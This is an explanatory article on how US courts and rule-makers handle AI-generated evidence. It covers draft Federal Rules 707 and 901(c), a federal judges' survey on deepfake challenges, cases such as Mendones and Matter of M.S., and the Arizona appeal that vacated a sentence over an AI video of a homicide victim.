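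The committee planned a mini-conference to hear from AI specialists and from criminal and civil lawyers. Lexvisio gives the date as 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes the conference's purpose in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as deciding whether the two draft rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

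The prospects for Rule 707 are uncertain. Bellin writes in an abstract posted by Solum that the federal proposal "did not survive" its comment period, but in May the committee rewrote the rule and kept it under discussion. Still, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the work on AI rules as stuck.

Even if the committee goes ahead, the rule will not take effect for years. Furman said in May that the deepfake rule could not take effect before 1 December 2028, even if the committee published it that summer. On the same timetable, a rule published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. AI systems will have changed a great deal by then, which is an argument for a general test of reliability rather than a detailed definition.

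Until then, lawyers opposing AI output offered without an expert have to use the existing rules. They can argue that the output is in substance expert opinion and ask the judge to apply Rule 702. They can also quote the committee's statement that a proponent should not be able to "evade the reliability requirements of Rule 702" by using a lay witness. The statement is from a draft note and is not binding, but a judge may find its reasoning persuasive.

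### Ontario, England and Australia

Bellin reports that US states have not agreed on a solution either. In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported at the start of November that the committee expected to have the rule text that month.

Courts in England and Australia have focused on requiring people to disclose AI use. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports an instruction in line with the Civil Justice Council's recommendation on expert reports. The Federal Court of Australia's practice note is already in force and requires disclosure of AI use that may affect evidence.

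Disclosure may be enough in an English civil trial, even though it doesn't settle whether the evidence is reliable. A judge nearly always decides the case without a jury, and can hear a doubtful AI-generated figure and give it little weight. US judges have more reason to decide on reliability first, because jurors who have heard that a computer identified the defendant may not disregard it, even when instructed to.

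## How do courts deal with recordings that AI faked or created?

Courts have to determine whether a disputed recording is a deepfake, which is a realistic recording or image that someone made or altered with AI and passes off as genuine. If a party says openly that AI made a recording, the court instead has to decide how it may be used. In 2025 a California judge ended a lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes. In September 2026 an Arizona appeals court vacated a prison sentence because of a video that everyone in the courtroom knew was AI-made.

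### Draft Rule 901(c)

The low federal threshold for authentication applies to recordings too, and testimony from someone who knows the speaker's voice usually meets it. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a settlement dispute in Virginia, the defendant said a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and found the recording authenticated because a witness recognised the defendant's voice.

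Capra, the reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks this threshold is too low for deepfakes, because a good one can fool people who know the speaker. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c), under which an opponent who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the opponent does so, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

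The draft would change both who decides whether a recording is genuine and how much proof is needed. At present, the judge only checks that a reasonable jury could believe the recording is genuine, then leaves the question to the jury. Under the draft, the judge would decide whether a credibly challenged recording is probably genuine, and would keep it from the jury if it is not. Capra argues that judges will be better at this than jurors because judges will see the problem repeatedly.

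Suppose a tenant sues her landlord and offers a voicemail in which he appears to threaten her. A neighbour who has known him for years swears the voice is his.

| What the landlord offers in reply | Current Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| His lawyer's statement that the voicemail might be a deepfake | The jury hears the voicemail | The jury hears the voicemail |
| Phone records showing no such call, and an expert who finds signs of synthetic speech | The jury probably still hears it, because it could believe the neighbour | The tenant must persuade the judge that it is probably genuine |

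In the second situation, the neighbour's testimony would not ordinarily be enough under the draft, according to the committee's explanatory note. The tenant might have to hand over her phone so that an examiner could check when the voicemail arrived and whether the call log matches. If she has lost the phone and the judge thinks the voicemail is equally likely to be genuine or fake, the judge would have to exclude it.

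The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI. If someone had spliced the voicemail together by hand from real recordings, the low threshold would still apply, although the result would be just as false. The landlord may also be able to prove that he never said the words, but not how someone faked them. Capra accepts that the wording may cover too little, but he prefers that to covering all AI, which might let opponents challenge a genuine security video because software had sharpened it.

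### What 931 judges reported

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed all federal trial and bankruptcy judges about deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results. Of the 931 judges who responded (45%), only 15 said a litigant had ever challenged a recording or photograph in their cases as a deepfake. Ten of them reported one challenge across 2024 and 2025, one reported two, and four reported three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28.

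Deepfake challenges therefore seem to be rare in federal trial courts, but the survey cannot show how many deepfakes reach those courts. A fake that nobody suspects goes unchallenged, so the judge has nothing to report. Some of the challenges may have been baseless. The survey left out state courts, which handle most family disputes and requests for protective orders. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could cheaply clone his voice to produce a threatening message, and that a judge shown the recording would sign a restraining order "every single time".

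The researchers could trace only four of the reported disputes in court records, and none had produced a useful ruling on whether a recording was a deepfake. In one, the expert report challenging a video came too late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip, which is not a deepfake. The docket of a third contained no sign of the dispute.

The fourth, *United States v. Hernandez*, is the most worrying. An informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to an innocent person being indicted. The government later had that case dismissed without explaining why. The details came out only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The researchers do not say whether the informant used AI, but the case shows that court records may not reveal false evidence. No document in the innocent person's case disclosed that the evidence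 was false.

The survey also suggests that the draft's first step matches what most judges would already do. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing from the challenger. Of the 679 who described that showing, 42% wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and 3% wanted an expert.

The draft note says that "a broad claim of 'deepfake' is not enough", but it doesn't address a specific denial under oath. Suppose the landlord has no phone records or expert but swears that he never left the voicemail. He would know whether he left it, and a reasonable jury could believe him, so his denial might count as evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. If judges accept such denials, anyone willing to swear to one can force the proponent to meet the higher standard. But if judges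 require an expert, a litigant who can't afford one may be unable to challenge a real deepfake.

### *Mendones* and the limits of detection

The plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was monotone and the mouth did not match the words. She compared the videos with a genuine one of the same witness and concluded that they were deepfakes. One file's metadata indicated that an iPhone 6 had recorded it, but the plaintiffs' account required features found only on the iPhone 15 or later. She also found images, supposedly from a doorbell camera, in which a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background.

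Kolakowski dismissed the case in 2025 as a sanction. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them. Her statement is a more useful warning than the dismissal. Capra says the *Mendones* videos were apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever", and judges who can spot such fakes by eye may have no way to detect more convincing ones.

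Chatbots have not reliably identified AI-generated videos. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's video generator Sora and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, according to an article reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The test covered general-purpose chatbots from early 2026 or before, so it is weak evidence about specialised detectors or newer models. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner whose article the committee also reproduced, writes that detection software can do well in the laboratory but much worse on compressed videos or videos made with new techniques.

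Even an accurate detector can mislead a judge who doesn't know how common fakes are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 1% of recordings are fake, then out of 1,000 recordings it will flag 9 of the 10 fakes and about 50 of the 990 genuine ones, so a flagged recording has only about a 15% chance of being fake. If a quarter of the recordings are fake, which might be true of those that opponents seriously challenge, the chance rises to 86%. A judge should therefore be wary of running a detector on every exhibit, and more willing to use one when there is some other reason for doubt.

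Daniel considers examining the phone or camera more reliable than examining the file. A real photograph normally sits among others taken around the same time, and the device keeps records of when and how it was created. If a screenshot of a threatening message has no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups, someone probably made it up. But a person can photograph a fake image on a monitor, and the phone will record a new and apparently genuine photograph. Examining devices also costs money, and the party who made the fake may control the only device.

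Camera makers are adopting C2PA, a standard that attaches a cryptographic record of a photograph's origin when it is taken. The record can also include later edits. This should help honest parties prove that their recordings are real. For now, a missing record means little, because most photographs submitted as evidence don't have one.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

The opposite danger is that people will call genuine recordings fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend", because people who lie about real evidence benefit from public knowledge that convincing fakes exist. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Nevada casino said that deepfake speech had been inserted into footage of his encounter with security staff, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police and the casino's owner answered what the judge called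 his "personal belief" with declarations and a forensic report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

New York's highest court has gone furthest towards requiring the party offering a recording to prove that it isn't a deepfake. In *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), a family court case, videos appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The court held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated them. The majority reasoned that furniture matching the real room was not enough, because deepfakes often build on real images of real places. It also noted that someone who had possessed the videos had technical skills.

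Judge Singas objected in dissent that there was no evidence of fabrication, and cited draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach. The majority's point about the furniture is reasonable, since anyone with a genuine video of a room could use it to make a fake video set in that room. But if a party must disprove fakery whenever an opponent has some technical skill, many genuine recordings will be excluded. That would be especially harmful in abuse cases, where a recording may be the only evidence besides the victim's word.

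In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court took the approach Singas preferred and upheld the use of a video of sexual abuse because the defendant had only speculated that it was a deepfake. The trial court had still let him argue to the jury that the video was fake. Draft Rule 901(c) doesn't directly stop that kind of argument. Its explanatory note says judges can exclude general demonstrations of how easy it is to fake things, and can stop lawyers from making accusations with no basis in the evidence.

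### Does the rule need to change?

Ed Cheng, a law professor, argues that courts don't need a special rule. As deepfakes become common, he expects jurors to trust recordings less and to rely more on the witness who presents them. Capra replies that jurors may be fooled for years before that happens, and that a general distrust of video would not help them tell a real one from a fake. Capra has the better argument on this point, because if jurors discount every recording equally, a genuine one loses much of its value, while a faker may still gain something.

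The case for the draft's first step is weaker than the case for its second, because *Amyda* shows that judges can already reject bare speculation. The second step's higher standard would add more, since under current law a judge who thinks a recording is probably fake may still have to let the jury hear it. Among judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted the rules amended, compared with 5 of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to conclude much from, but experience does not seem to have convinced most of them that they need a new rule.

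As of May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had prepared the draft but not approved it. Capra had suggested publishing it for comment that spring, since the committee could withdraw it if deepfakes remained rare. Members instead kept studying it, along with Rule 707.

### A dead man's AI statement in *State v. Horcasitas*

Draft Rule 901(c) would not cover a recording that everyone agrees is AI-made, such as an accident reconstruction shown to illustrate an expert's testimony. The opposing party can question the expert about the reconstruction's assumptions. But in *State v. Horcasitas*, an AI figure spoke for a dead man, who could not be questioned.

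Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. A jury rejected his claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter, according to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026). US courts let victims' relatives give impact statements at sentencing about how the crime has affected them. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, followed by an AI video of him. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that legal experts believe this was the first such use of AI at a sentencing.

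The figure began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and that it believed in forgiveness. The video also included real footage of Pelkey. WOKV reports that Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told ABC News he had received no advance notice of the video. However, Lamm did not object at the hearing.

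Judge Todd Lang responded to the video, "I loved that AI." Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, reports that Lang found the video "genuine" and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about. He also said he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". He then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available without aggravating factors, which prosecutors had not alleged. Prosecutors had asked for nine years (nine and a half, according to WOKV) and the defence for seven.

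On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the lifelike figure had given invented words "undue emotional weight". The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales was close to Pelkey, her brother, and believed he would have said these things. It added that the words were consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read at the hearing. The state and Pelkey's relatives also argued that the video was clearly credited as his sister's work and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

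### Why the appeals court ordered a new sentence

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence. The three judges compared the AI video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which were used in an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose*. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, explains that the court in *Rose* had considered those photographs close to the limit. The photographs at least recorded something that happened, whereas the judges wrote that the AI video "does not reflect actual events" and came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

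The judges objected to the video presenting Wales's opinion about her brother as his own, not to the opinion itself. Bot Mutiny quotes them as saying that this "erases the interpretive distance" between the two. The figure in the video had called it "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. The video opened by explaining that AI had made it, but "no disclaimer could cure that error". The judges allowed the real footage.

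Lang's remarks support their reasoning. He told the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", according to News-Press NOW, so he understood that the words expressed the family's view. But he also treated Pelkey's forgiveness as a fact and drew a conclusion from what Pelkey had not asked for. Pelkey's own writing could not show that he would have forgiven the person who killed him, even if it showed that he was a forgiving man.

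The court's finding of prejudice is harder to defend. Because Horcasitas had not objected at sentencing, he had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard. The judges admitted that they could not tell from the record exactly how the video affected the sentence, but said "there is no question it played a role" and that it made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Yet the video's message was forgiveness, and Lang still imposed the maximum. The family had asked for the maximum, so he may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the video. He also let Horcasitas serve a separate endangerment sentence of more than two years at the same time. Law360 reports Lamm's view that this left his client with less total time than prosecutors had wanted.

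The video may still have increased the sentence. Seeing a likeable man apparently speak and forgive his killer could make his death seem a greater loss and a long sentence more deserved. Nobody can tell from Lang's remarks whether this happened. The ruling is easier to justify as a limit on what a judge may consider than as a finding that the video added years to Horcasitas's prison sentence.

Wales told Gault that she meant to sway the judge, and that victims' families should have every chance to convey a whole life in a two-hour hearing. She also said that no jury saw the video and that Lang mentioned it only once in about half an hour. Bot Mutiny notes, however, that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. Her argument has some force, since impact statements are meant to be moving. But the ruling still lets families show real recordings and say in their own voices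 what they think the victim would have wanted.

Wales plans to do that at the new sentencing by reading the same script herself. Lang is due to preside again, which is a little odd given the ruling that the video made his first sentencing unfair. He will know that he must disregard the video, but he has already seen it and said he loved it. As of early October 2026, the new hearing had no date, and neither Gault nor Bot Mutiny had reported any request for the Arizona Supreme Court to review the decision.
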